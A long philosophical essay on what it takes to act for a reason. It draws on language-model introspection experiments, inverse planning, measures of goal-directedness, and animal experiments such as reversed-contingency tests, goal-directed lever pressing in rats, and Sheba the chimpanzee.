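G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed this up with Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, for example, and began its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked whether somebody else had written the beginning. In five subject areas, the model gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that somebody had. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a similar swap could make it deny having written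 its own words. The swap worked even when the researchers made it just before the model gave its verdict. This suggests that the model was comparing what it had written with a stored plan.

Choice blindness involves a similar judgement, but Johansson and colleagues changed the photograph without altering the participant's original preference, whereas Lindsey changed the word and also planted a state to match it. In both experiments, the agent could accept the choice as its own and still give a false explanation for it.

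Lindsey also told models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no planted thought, Anthropic's standard models never reported one.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download. At the best setting for detection, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 54% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept far less often. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, much as people do on Nisbett and Wilson's account.

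Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting a planted thought as such. They left the models' activations alone and told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and another model often called this a planted thought, and could not reliably tell a planted thought from the effect of the prompt even when "the prompt did it" was one of the options. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to the disturbance in its activations and suppress other features that would make it answer "no". When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected planted thoughts 64% of the time instead of 11%, though false alarms also rose from none to 7%.

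Singh and colleagues argue that real introspection requires a representation of the model's own representations, and that even perfectly accurate reports would not prove that it has one. This is a fair point about introspection, but a report can be true and depend on what it describes without meeting that standard. The wrong guesses matter more here, because a model that can tell that something unusual moved it, but not what, cannot cite its reason. All these experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results do not show how accurate such reports can become.

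### What a true report would leave open

Suppose a model chooses between two flats for itself and says it picked the first because that flat was quiet. Suppose researchers also confirm that the quiet moved it, and that its report would have been different if something else had. We could then rule out confabulation, at least in this case. We could also use the report to predict that the model would switch to the second flat if builders started work next door to the first.

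Even if the model's report were accurate, we would not yet know that the model had treated quiet as counting in favour of the flat. A thermostat's display accurately shows the temperature at which it will turn on the heating, and changing the setting changes both the display and what the thermostat does. Yet nobody thinks the thermostat has a reason to turn on the heating. A language model differs from a thermostat in many ways, some of which may matter, but the accuracy of its report cannot be one of them.

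The same is true of people. Even if Radio Man could report his disposition perfectly, he might still see no reason to turn on a radio.

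## Inferring aims from behaviour alone

An observer often has no report of the agent's aims, because the agent is an infant, an animal or a stranger who speaks another language. People still say with some confidence what such agents are trying to do.

Suppose someone watches the baker through a window as she takes the blue jar from the shelf. She may want flour and believe the jar holds flour, or want plaster and believe it holds plaster. Either pair of attitudes would lead her to the jar. The observer cannot work out her desire or her belief without assuming something about the other.

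### Assigning aims and beliefs together

Davidson discussed a similar problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of the language spoken by a man named Kurt. She notices that Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. She could use the meaning of his words to work out what he believes, or the reverse, but she starts out knowing neither. Davidson proposed that she assume Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. She can then take "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining. Davidson later extended the method to desires, and the observer at the window can use it too. If the jar holds flour, and the baker knows what is in her own jars, she probably wants flour.

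Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson recommended it because he thought that an interpreter who could not see a creature as largely consistent and correct would have no grounds for crediting it with any beliefs.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a related method in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance) or from how its designers meant it to work (the design stance). It is usually much easier to take the intentional stance, which means supposing that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make a good move. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

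Davidson and Dennett differ over what a reason is. For Davidson, an agent acts for a reason only if the right attitudes cause her to act. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) attributes to Dennett the view that a reason is the best explanation that the agent or anyone else could give.

### What infants expect

People seem to attribute aims before they can talk. Psychologists cannot ask infants what they think, so they measure how long infants look at things. They show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then show two variations of the event. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that if infants look longer at one variation, they must have told the two apart, and psychologists usually infer that that variation went against the infants' expectations.

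Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, tested whether infants take a reach to be directed at an object or at a place. Infants watched an actor reach for and grasp one of two toys that sat side by side. Once the infants lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The actor then reached either along a new path for the same toy or along the old path for the other toy.

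Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, as if they had expected her to reach for the same one wherever it was. They did not do this when an inanimate object about the size of her arm touched the toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern for the actor's reach. Six-month-olds showed the pattern for a human hand, but not for an inanimate object with finger-like parts that grasped the toy.

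The second toy is important. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* notes that infants who have only seen a hand reach for an object on its own typically do not look longer if the hand later passes over that object for another. This makes sense, because a person who takes the only toy on the table has not shown that she prefers it.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) studied whether infants expect an agent to take an efficient path. One group of 12-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. A control group saw the small circle make the same jump with no barrier in the way. Both groups then saw two animations without a barrier. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other, it jumped as before.

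The first group looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen the circle jump many times and had never seen it go straight. The control group looked equally long at both. The first group seem to have taken the jump as a way of getting past the barrier, and to have expected the circle to stop jumping when it no longer needed to.

Two of the researchers, Csibra and Gergely (1998), later argued in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants can do this without attributing any beliefs or desires to the circle. They compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites an outcome that would justify crossing. "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire to the chicken. They think infants begin with explanations of the first kind, which require considering only the action, the obstacles and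 the outcome. Children need explanations of the second kind when someone acts on a false belief. If the jar holds plaster, there is no flour in it to explain the baker's behaviour, so the observer has to mention what she believes is in it.

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, think that even the first kind of explanation credits infants with too much if it has them judge that the circle is rational. They think infants simply expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements to circumstances, so an infant who had seen a rat swim through a flooded maze would not be surprised to see it run through the same maze after it was drained. Because people often pursue goals inefficiently, Premack and Premack also ask what infants would make of a ball that jumped much higher than it had to, or flipped a few times on the way over.

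Both sides agree that the infants attributed a goal to the circle, which had none because it was only a shape in an animation. Csibra and Gergely found the same reaction even after removing cues that might make a shape look alive, such as moving by itself. However infants reach this conclusion, an efficient path can lead them to attribute a goal to something that has none.

### Inverse planning

Computer scientists and psychologists have given this kind of inference a mathematical form. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand one another by running this process backwards, using Bayes' rule:

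P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

- P(goal | environment) is the prior, the probability that the agent has this goal before anyone sees it move.
- P(actions | goal, environment) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would act in this way in these surroundings.
- P(goal | actions, environment) is the posterior, the probability that the agent has this goal given what it has done.

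The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posteriors, we multiply the two terms on the right for each possible goal, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Baker and colleagues build the assumption of rationality into the likelihood. They suppose that every step carries a penalty, and that agents usually, but not always, choose the route to their goal with the smallest total penalty. A number called β sets how reliably they do so. If β is very high, the agent almost never takes a detour, and if β is zero, it moves at random.

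Their mazes contained a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, and several possible goals. Suppose an agent is heading for either A or B, which are both on the far side of the wall, and that the routes have these lengths:

| Goal | Round the end of the wall | Through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 steps | 12 steps |
| B | 13 steps | 10 steps |

For simplicity, let the probability of each route be proportional to e^(−β × steps), with β = 1. The agent goes round the end of the wall.

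1. If its goal is A, the probability of this is e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or about 0.88.
2. If its goal is B, the probability is e⁻¹³ / (e⁻¹³ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.05.
3. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the posterior for A is (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.95.

Going round the wall would be a detour on the way to B, so it is strong evidence for A. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have to go round it to reach either goal, and the probability of A would stay at 0.5. The evidence is also weaker if the agent is less reliable. With β = 0.2, the probability of A rises only to about 0.63.

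Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 99 short animations of this kind and asked how likely each of three goals was. The probabilities from their best model, in which an agent occasionally changes its goal, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal. However, a much simpler rule, that the agent is probably after whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule failed mainly when the latest step fitted both A and B. In such cases people still rated A nearly twice as likely if the agent had passed up the gap, which suggests that they considered the whole path.

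Baker and colleagues told the participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, each on its way to a goal. The results therefore show how people work out which goal an agent has once they assume it has one, but not how people could tell an agent with a goal from something without one.

What counts as a detour also depends on the agent's body. Someone in a wheelchair who goes the long way round to avoid a flight of steps has not shown that she is heading somewhere else. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse planning to agents with limbs, in surroundings where objects can fall. The model can recognise, for example, that someone is removing one block so that the blocks above it will drop into place. It matched people's judgements better than a version without the physics.

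An observer can learn more by choosing the agent's surroundings. In the example, watching the agent pass the wall nearly settles whether it wants A or B if the wall has a gap, but reveals nothing about this if the wall is solid. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes a method for choosing the environments expected to reveal the most about how an agent thinks.

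### One behaviour, many aims

Inverse planning works only if the observer already has a good idea of how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer this too. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function scores each possible action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

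Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards are |

The first explanation is that she likes tea and gets what she likes. The second is that she dislikes tea and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The third is that she doesn't care and takes tea anyway. Watching her for longer does not help, because all three predict tea every time. Offering her other drinks does not help either. If she takes tea over water and water over coffee, we can give water a reward of 0.5 in the first explanation and −0.5 in the second, and both still fit. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since there could always be a planner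 that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour.

The second explanation is ridiculous, and we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. They prove that this does not solve the problem, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Their argument goes roughly like this:

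1. From any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, we can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given a description of the behaviour, we need to add very little to describe an agent that wants nothing and just behaves in that way. So this explanation is among the simplest.
3. Given any pair that fits, we need to add very little to reverse both the rewards and the way the planner responds to them. So every explanation has a mirror image that is about as simple, in which the agent wants the opposite.

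Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To find out how much someone wants the chocolate, an observer would have to decide how much of her offer was due to the number. The conjecture is plausible, but they do not need it to show that simplicity is not enough, because the mirror image is already a problem.

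Knowing that natural selection shaped the agent also would not rule out that it always chooses what it hates. A creature that hated food and always chose what it hated would eat just as well as one that liked food and chose what it liked.

We could still usually be right about what other people want. We often agree about it, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. But people do not share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

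### Measuring goal-directedness

We can also ask how strongly an agent's behaviour supports attributing a particular goal to it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a measure on Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals when doing so helps us to predict behaviour. They first find the best prediction of the agent's choices that we could make by supposing that it pursues the goal with some degree of competence. They then calculate how much better this prediction is than guessing at random:

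score = average log-probability of the agent's choices on the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability on a random guess

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. Using natural logarithms, the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the second term is −0.69. The mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two directions. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

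A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour would be just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make its score negative instead. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that the mouse isn't mistakenly running the wrong way every time it tries to reach the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot rule out this sort of explanation by observation.

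The score depends heavily on which goals we consider. An agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it uninformative to measure how far a language model aims to produce the text it produces. An agent may also score low because it has a goal that nobody thought to include. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop another mouse from eating the cheese, and it would behave the same way in a simple maze in each case.

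The measure also has trouble with false beliefs. Suppose the baker opens one jar after another, but there is no flour in the kitchen. She cannot affect whether she finds flour, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Yet she is plainly looking for flour, and has a motivating reason to open each jar. MacDermott and colleagues can fairly reply that a low score shows only a lack of evidence. A better measure would have to account for where she believes the flour is, so we would again have to work out her beliefs and aims together.

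### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. In their view, whether something meets each of these conditions depends on a choice:

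- **Boundary.** A person who is using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causes we include in our model of it.
- **Goal.** We can say that a thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. We need some principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
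- **Adaptation.** If a system always gives the same response to the same input, we can say that it adapts to its input, or that it follows a fixed rule and never adapts.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They are right that we have to make such choices, but they go further and call them arbitrary. If someone opens a window, a working thermostat turns up the heating and the stuck one does not. If our frame gives both the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we will wrongly expect the stuck one to respond. So some frames are better than others, at least for predicting what will happen when circumstances change.

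Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They also doubt that researchers can avoid the problem by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This shows that different settings can serve the same goal, but it is weak evidence that goals can't be detected inside a system, because the program used only the raw settings and a better method might have found a pattern.

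### Predictable attraction

An observer who saw Radio Man go round the furniture to reach one radio after another would soon conclude, using inverse planning, that his goal was to have the radios on, and Radio Man would score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The observer would be right about what Radio Man is disposed to bring about, but would still see no point in it. So both tests can show that behaviour has a goal, in the sense that it is organised around an outcome, without showing that the agent treats anything as counting in favour of that outcome.

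Observers can find out more by changing the circumstances. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it whines in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Psychologists similarly make a reward worthless and see whether an animal keeps working for it.

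We could also test the women at the jar this way. If someone moves the flour to a tin and both women see it, the baker will go to the tin, while the woman drawn to blue will still go to the jar. This shows which feature matters to each. But a third woman, simply drawn to flour, would also go to the tin. We might then watch what each does with the flour, since the baker will mix it with yeast and stop looking for more when she has enough. This would reveal her wider aims, but the man who gets nothing from counting grass has wider aims too.

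Dennett might reply that we would find a difference in behaviour if we kept watching. Suppose we offer Radio Man a harmless pill that will remove his disposition. He would probably take it, whereas someone who turned on radios because she loved music would refuse a pill that removed that love. We can learn something from their choices about what each of them sees in turning on a radio, but this test does not reliably separate those who act for a reason from those who do not. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would gladly take a pill to end his craving, even though he may take the drug for a reason. A dog could not understand the offer, whether or not it had a reason for whining at the door.

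## Whether animals without language act for reasons

A dog cannot tell us why it whines at the door, but we can change what the whining achieves and see whether the dog keeps whining. Psychologists have run similar experiments on chicks, pigeons, rats and chimpanzees. These experiments can distinguish being attracted to an object from doing something to get it, even though the two usually look alike.

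### Food that runs away

A hungry chick that sees a bowl of food walks up to it and eats, so it seems to be walking in order to eat. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger tested this by putting chicks in a runway where the bowl moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. If a chick one metre from the bowl walked half a metre towards it, the gap grew to a metre and a half. If it instead walked one metre away, the bowl travelled two metres and caught up. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, and practice hardly helped.

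The obvious explanation is that the chicks failed the test because they walk towards food whatever the walking achieves, but they may instead have wanted to reach the food and been unable to master a strange way of getting there. Someone reversing a car with a trailer for the first time tends to steer the wrong way, even though she knows where she wants the trailer to go. Failing a test like this is therefore weaker evidence than passing it would have been.

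Animals are also drawn to things that merely signal food. In *Pavlovian Appetitive Contingencies and Approach Versus Withdrawal to Conditioned Stimuli in Pigeons*, Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst (1974) found that pigeons approached and pecked a key that lit up when food was coming, and kept their distance from one that signalled no food. In a common version for rats, a lever slides out of the wall a few seconds before a pellet drops into a tray. Pressing the lever does nothing. Some rats go to the tray, but others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff and gnaw it.

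Perhaps such animals have learned that approaching things around feeding time is rewarded. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, ruled this out for chicks by force-feeding them from hatching, so that they had never walked up to food or pecked at it. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but they did not do this when the key signalled sand.

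### Goal-directed action

Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on what the animal has learned about its effects and on how much the animal now values them. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this into a test of whether an animal acts intentionally, in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They proposed two criteria:

- **Sensitivity to effects.** The animal does something because it has learned that this brings about a certain outcome. If the behaviour stops having that effect, the animal does it less.
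- **Sensitivity to value.** The animal does it because it wants that outcome. If the outcome loses its value, the animal does it less.

One way to test whether behaviour is sensitive to its effects is to make the behaviour prevent food from arriving. Hurley reports in *Making sense of animals* that rats keep approaching the place where food usually appears even when approaching it stops the food from coming, but that they press a lever less when pressing no longer gets them food.

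Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats' lever pressing is sensitive to the value of the food it earns. They let hungry rats earn one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had earned, and others ill after eating the free ones, until the rats refused the pellets that had made them ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food. Rats that had turned against the earned pellets pressed less than those that had turned against the free ones.

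Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the final test that pressing now led to something nasty, because it led to nothing. They seem to have learned separately that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were no longer worth having, and then put the two together.

The same movement can stop being goal-directed with practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less after the food lost its value if they had earned 100 pellets beforehand, but not if they had earned 500. Psychologists call the well-practised pressing a habit. People also act from habit, for example when they set off for work on a day off.

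Later experiments complicated the result. If rats become averse to sugar but do not taste it again before the test, they press the lever about as much as before. Adams and Dickinson had made their rats ill several times, so the rats had tasted the food again after it first made them ill. Hurley points out that approach behaves in the opposite way:

| Behaviour | Does it decline when it stops producing food? | Does it decline when the food loses its value? |
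|---|---|---|
| Approaching the food | No | Yes, at once |
| Pressing a lever | Yes | Yes, but only after the rat tastes the food again |

A rat can be averse to sugar and still work for it. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, thinks this counts against explaining the pressing by a mere association between lever and sugar, because the aversion should then have weakened the pressing immediately. In his simplified version of the experiment, the rat gets more sugar during the test and only then stops pressing, so it might simply have learned afresh that pressing brings something unpleasant. The evidence is better when the rat tastes the sugar beforehand, away from the lever, and then presses less from the start.

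### Rats that returned to a painful rod

Animals can work for an outcome that seems only to harm them. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked them when they touched it. The researchers had made neurons light-sensitive in part of the rats' amygdala, a brain region that helps give things motivational significance. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated these neurons. In a control group, the laser had no effect on the neurons.

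The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many also kicked bedding towards it, as rats do when something threatens them. The stimulated rats kept coming back, and in 20-minute sessions they received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, but most also chewed the rod, which no control rat did.

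When Warlow and colleagues blocked the way to the rod with a barrier that hid it, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over, each about five times per session. Rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, more than three times as often as for a sound from their home cage. But the same laser did not attract them to a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks.

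In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment while stimulating different types of neuron. Rats in the two groups that were attracted to the rod averaged about 14 shocks a day, compared with 1.75 for controls. Their average fell to two or three when the researchers turned off the laser and rose to about 11 when they turned it back on.

Enjoyment of the laser does not explain the attraction in at least some of the rats. When they could turn on the laser without any shock, about 40% of the rats in these groups did not do so, although these rats had earlier taken nearly as many shocks as the others.

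These experiments affect how we should understand the criterion of sensitivity to value. Psychologists largely equate how much an animal values an outcome with how strongly the outcome motivates it. By this measure, the rats valued the rod highly while the laser was on. But their flinching suggests that the rod hurt as much as ever, and nothing they did suggests that they found anything good in it. Like Radio Man with his radios, they were drawn to the rod without any apparent point. An animal could therefore meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria while pursuing something it does not like at all.

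### Reasons that hold only in some contexts

The chimpanzee Sheba faced a problem much like that of Hershberger's chicks. The psychologist Sarah Boysen showed her two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the remaining dish. She could get more sweets only by pointing to the dish with fewer, but she kept pointing to the fuller one. Psychologists call this kind of task a reversed-contingency test.

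Sheba already knew the numerals from 1 to 4, so Boysen used them in place of the sweets. Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number and getting the larger reward. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount and getting the smaller one.

Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself pointing at a big pile of sweets. Children of about three have a similar difficulty when they have to point to an empty box to get the chocolate in another, and they do better if they can point with an arrow on a dial. Hurley prefers the explanation that numerals made a reason available to Sheba that the sweets did not. She cites a later experiment in which five chimpanzees had to choose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. Sweets should be harder to resist when the alternative is inedible, yet three of the chimpanzees did as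 well as they did with two numerals. Of the other two, one favoured the sweets and one the numerals. This gives Hurley's explanation some support, but five animals are too few to settle the matter.

Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons without general concepts. Someone who fully grasps a concept can apply it to any subject. If she knows that Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Carl, she can work out that Ann outranks Carl, and she can reason in the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. A monkey might be able to reason this way about rank but not about fruit. Hurley thinks it could still act for a reason when it works out that another monkey outranks it and avoids that monkey. It would have what she calls an island of practical rationality.

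People, too, can reason well about some problems and badly about others. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people have to choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95% of people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and they have to look for cheats.

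On Hurley's account, an animal needs two abilities to act for reasons of its own. First, it must be able to combine ends and means flexibly, using different means to the same end and the same means to different ends. This gives its reasons some generality, which Hurley accepts any reason must have, much as a reason to pick up one blue jar extends to others. Second, it must be able to make mistakes, which requires a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another.

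A thermostat does not meet the requirement about mistakes. If it lets a room get cold, nothing about its dispositions makes it true that it has failed to reach 20° rather than succeeded in reaching 15°. Hurley thinks an animal can make mistakes because the ways it controls its behavior are much more complex and have functions given by evolution, which they can fail to perform. She admits that this argument is not conclusive, but points out that philosophers have trouble explaining what makes something a mistake even for people who have concepts.

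Evolution alone does not seem to explain how an animal can make a mistake. A heart that beats irregularly is failing to do what it evolved to do, but it has not made a mistake. The rat that has turned against sugar is a better example. It presses a lever for sugar until it tastes some, and then presses less. Because its own reaction to the sugar changes what it does, the standard it falls short of seems to be partly its own. Still, the rat may not regard its earlier pressing as a mistake, whereas the baker recognises hers when she realises that she overlooked a jar of flour.

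### Glock's argument from facts

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock also argues that some animals act for reasons. In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), he relies on the view that reasons are facts and not states of mind. As Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some animals have goals of their own and pursue them flexibly, guided by how they take their surroundings to be.
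2. An animal that does something in order to achieve a goal does it with an intention.
3. The goal or intention with which someone acts is a reason for which she acts.
4. Reasons are facts, or what the agent takes to be facts.
5. So an animal that acts in the light of the facts around it acts in the light of reasons.

The flexibility requirement excludes some animals. Leopard frogs are said to snap at any small black spot, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not they are hungry. If so, a frog does not have a belief about the spot that it could combine with different desires. A pig that looks for mud only when it wants to wallow seems to have a separate belief and desire.

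The fourth step removes one obstacle to saying that animals without language act for reasons. An animal might have to think about its own mind to consider its reasons if they were states of mind, but if they are facts, it only has to notice its surroundings. It does not follow that noticing a fact and acting on it is enough for acting for a reason, since a woman who is merely disposed to reach for blue things does that too.

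Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, makes this objection to an earlier version of Glock's argument. He points out that a fact nobody has noticed does not move anyone to act, which is why Glock adds that the agent acts in the light of facts as she sees them. Keil thinks this addition leaves Glock's theory hardly different from a sensible version of Davidson's, on which reasons are the contents of beliefs and desires. He argues that, on either theory, something becomes a reason only when somebody adopts it as one, and that animals cannot do this because they do not take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

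Keil is right that the move from facts to reasons needs a further argument. But his requirement is too strong if it means that a creature must be able to state its reasons. Huckleberry Finn and the fire lieutenant both seemed to respond to good reasons that they could not state. Keil could reply that both could state reasons on other occasions. He would then have to explain why that ability affects whether Huck protected Jim for a reason, given that Huck did not use it when he protected him.

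In reply to the demand for language, Glock grants that animals cannot reflect on reasons as reasons, but argues that nobody could develop the ability to reflect on her reasons unless she already had some. This seems plausible about children, who presumably do things for reasons before they learn to discuss them. His opponents could say that the ability to act for reasons and the ability to reflect on them develop together. Keil doubts that there is any fact about which of a child's actions was the first she did for a reason.

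### Seeing a fact as favouring an action

According to *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026), Maria Alvarez holds that an animal can respond to reasons only if it is capable of "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", that is, thinking about what it should do or what is good. She does not make speech itself the test. Suppose a dog runs out of a burning house. The fire is a good reason to leave, and it makes the dog leave. But the dog may not be responding to the fire as something that counts in favour of leaving. Sceptics like Alvarez doubt that we could ever tell whether it is.

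For Korsgaard, self-consciousness separates acting for a reason from merely being drawn to something. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that instinct makes an animal perceive things as calling for certain responses. A mouse sees the cat as something to flee from, and it flees. A person can also be aware that her fear is inclining her to run, so she can ask whether the danger is a reason to run. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), Korsgaard calls the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to "normative self-government", and says that other animals lack it.

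Korsgaard describes a real difference between people and mice, but it is less clear that this difference determines who acts for a reason. Most people who run from a fire do not stop to ask whether the fire is a reason to run, yet it is their reason for running. If all that matters is that they could have asked, Korsgaard, like Keil, has to explain why an unused ability matters.

Alvarez's requirement is harder to dismiss, because acting for a reason does seem to involve treating something as counting in favour of what one does. But Niederl and Virányi point out that hardly any adult explicitly uses the concept of favouring when she responds to a reason. On their weaker account, seeing a fact as a reason means being competently attracted, given the facts, to do what the reason favours. Attraction is then part of responding to reasons, as long as it reliably follows them. Alvarez might well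 object that this account abandons the idea of normative thinking, but it does give experimenters something to look for.

### Unreliable informants and hidden tunnels

*Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2024) proposes a test for whether animals respond to reasons as reasons. Suppose Amy says it is raining. If I look out and see sunshine, I have evidence that she is wrong. If I learn instead that Amy is unreliable, I gain no evidence about the weather, but I should give less weight to what she said. Philosophers call this second kind of information an undermining defeater. The paper argues that responding to it properly requires assessing my evidence as evidence, so if an animal can do this, it can respond to a reason as a reason.

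Melis and Monsó cite a study by Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015), in which a person pointed to one of two containers to show a dog where the food was. At first the person was always right, but then she sometimes pointed to the empty container. When she became reliable again, dogs tended not to follow her pointing, though they would follow a new person's. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs may have thought something like "this informant is unreliable".

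Niederl and Virányi think the dogs may just have learned to associate this person's pointing with disappointment. In another study, chimpanzees chose between a small grape behind a magnifying lens and a large one behind a lens that made it look small, and they learned to pick the grape that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó take this as a sign that the chimpanzees distinguished how big a grape seemed from how big it was. Niederl and Virányi similarly object that the chimpanzees could have learned a simple rule to avoid the bigger-looking grape. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in *Science* that chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs. Niederl and Virányi reply that the new evidence in that study overrode the old evidence rather than just casting doubt on it.

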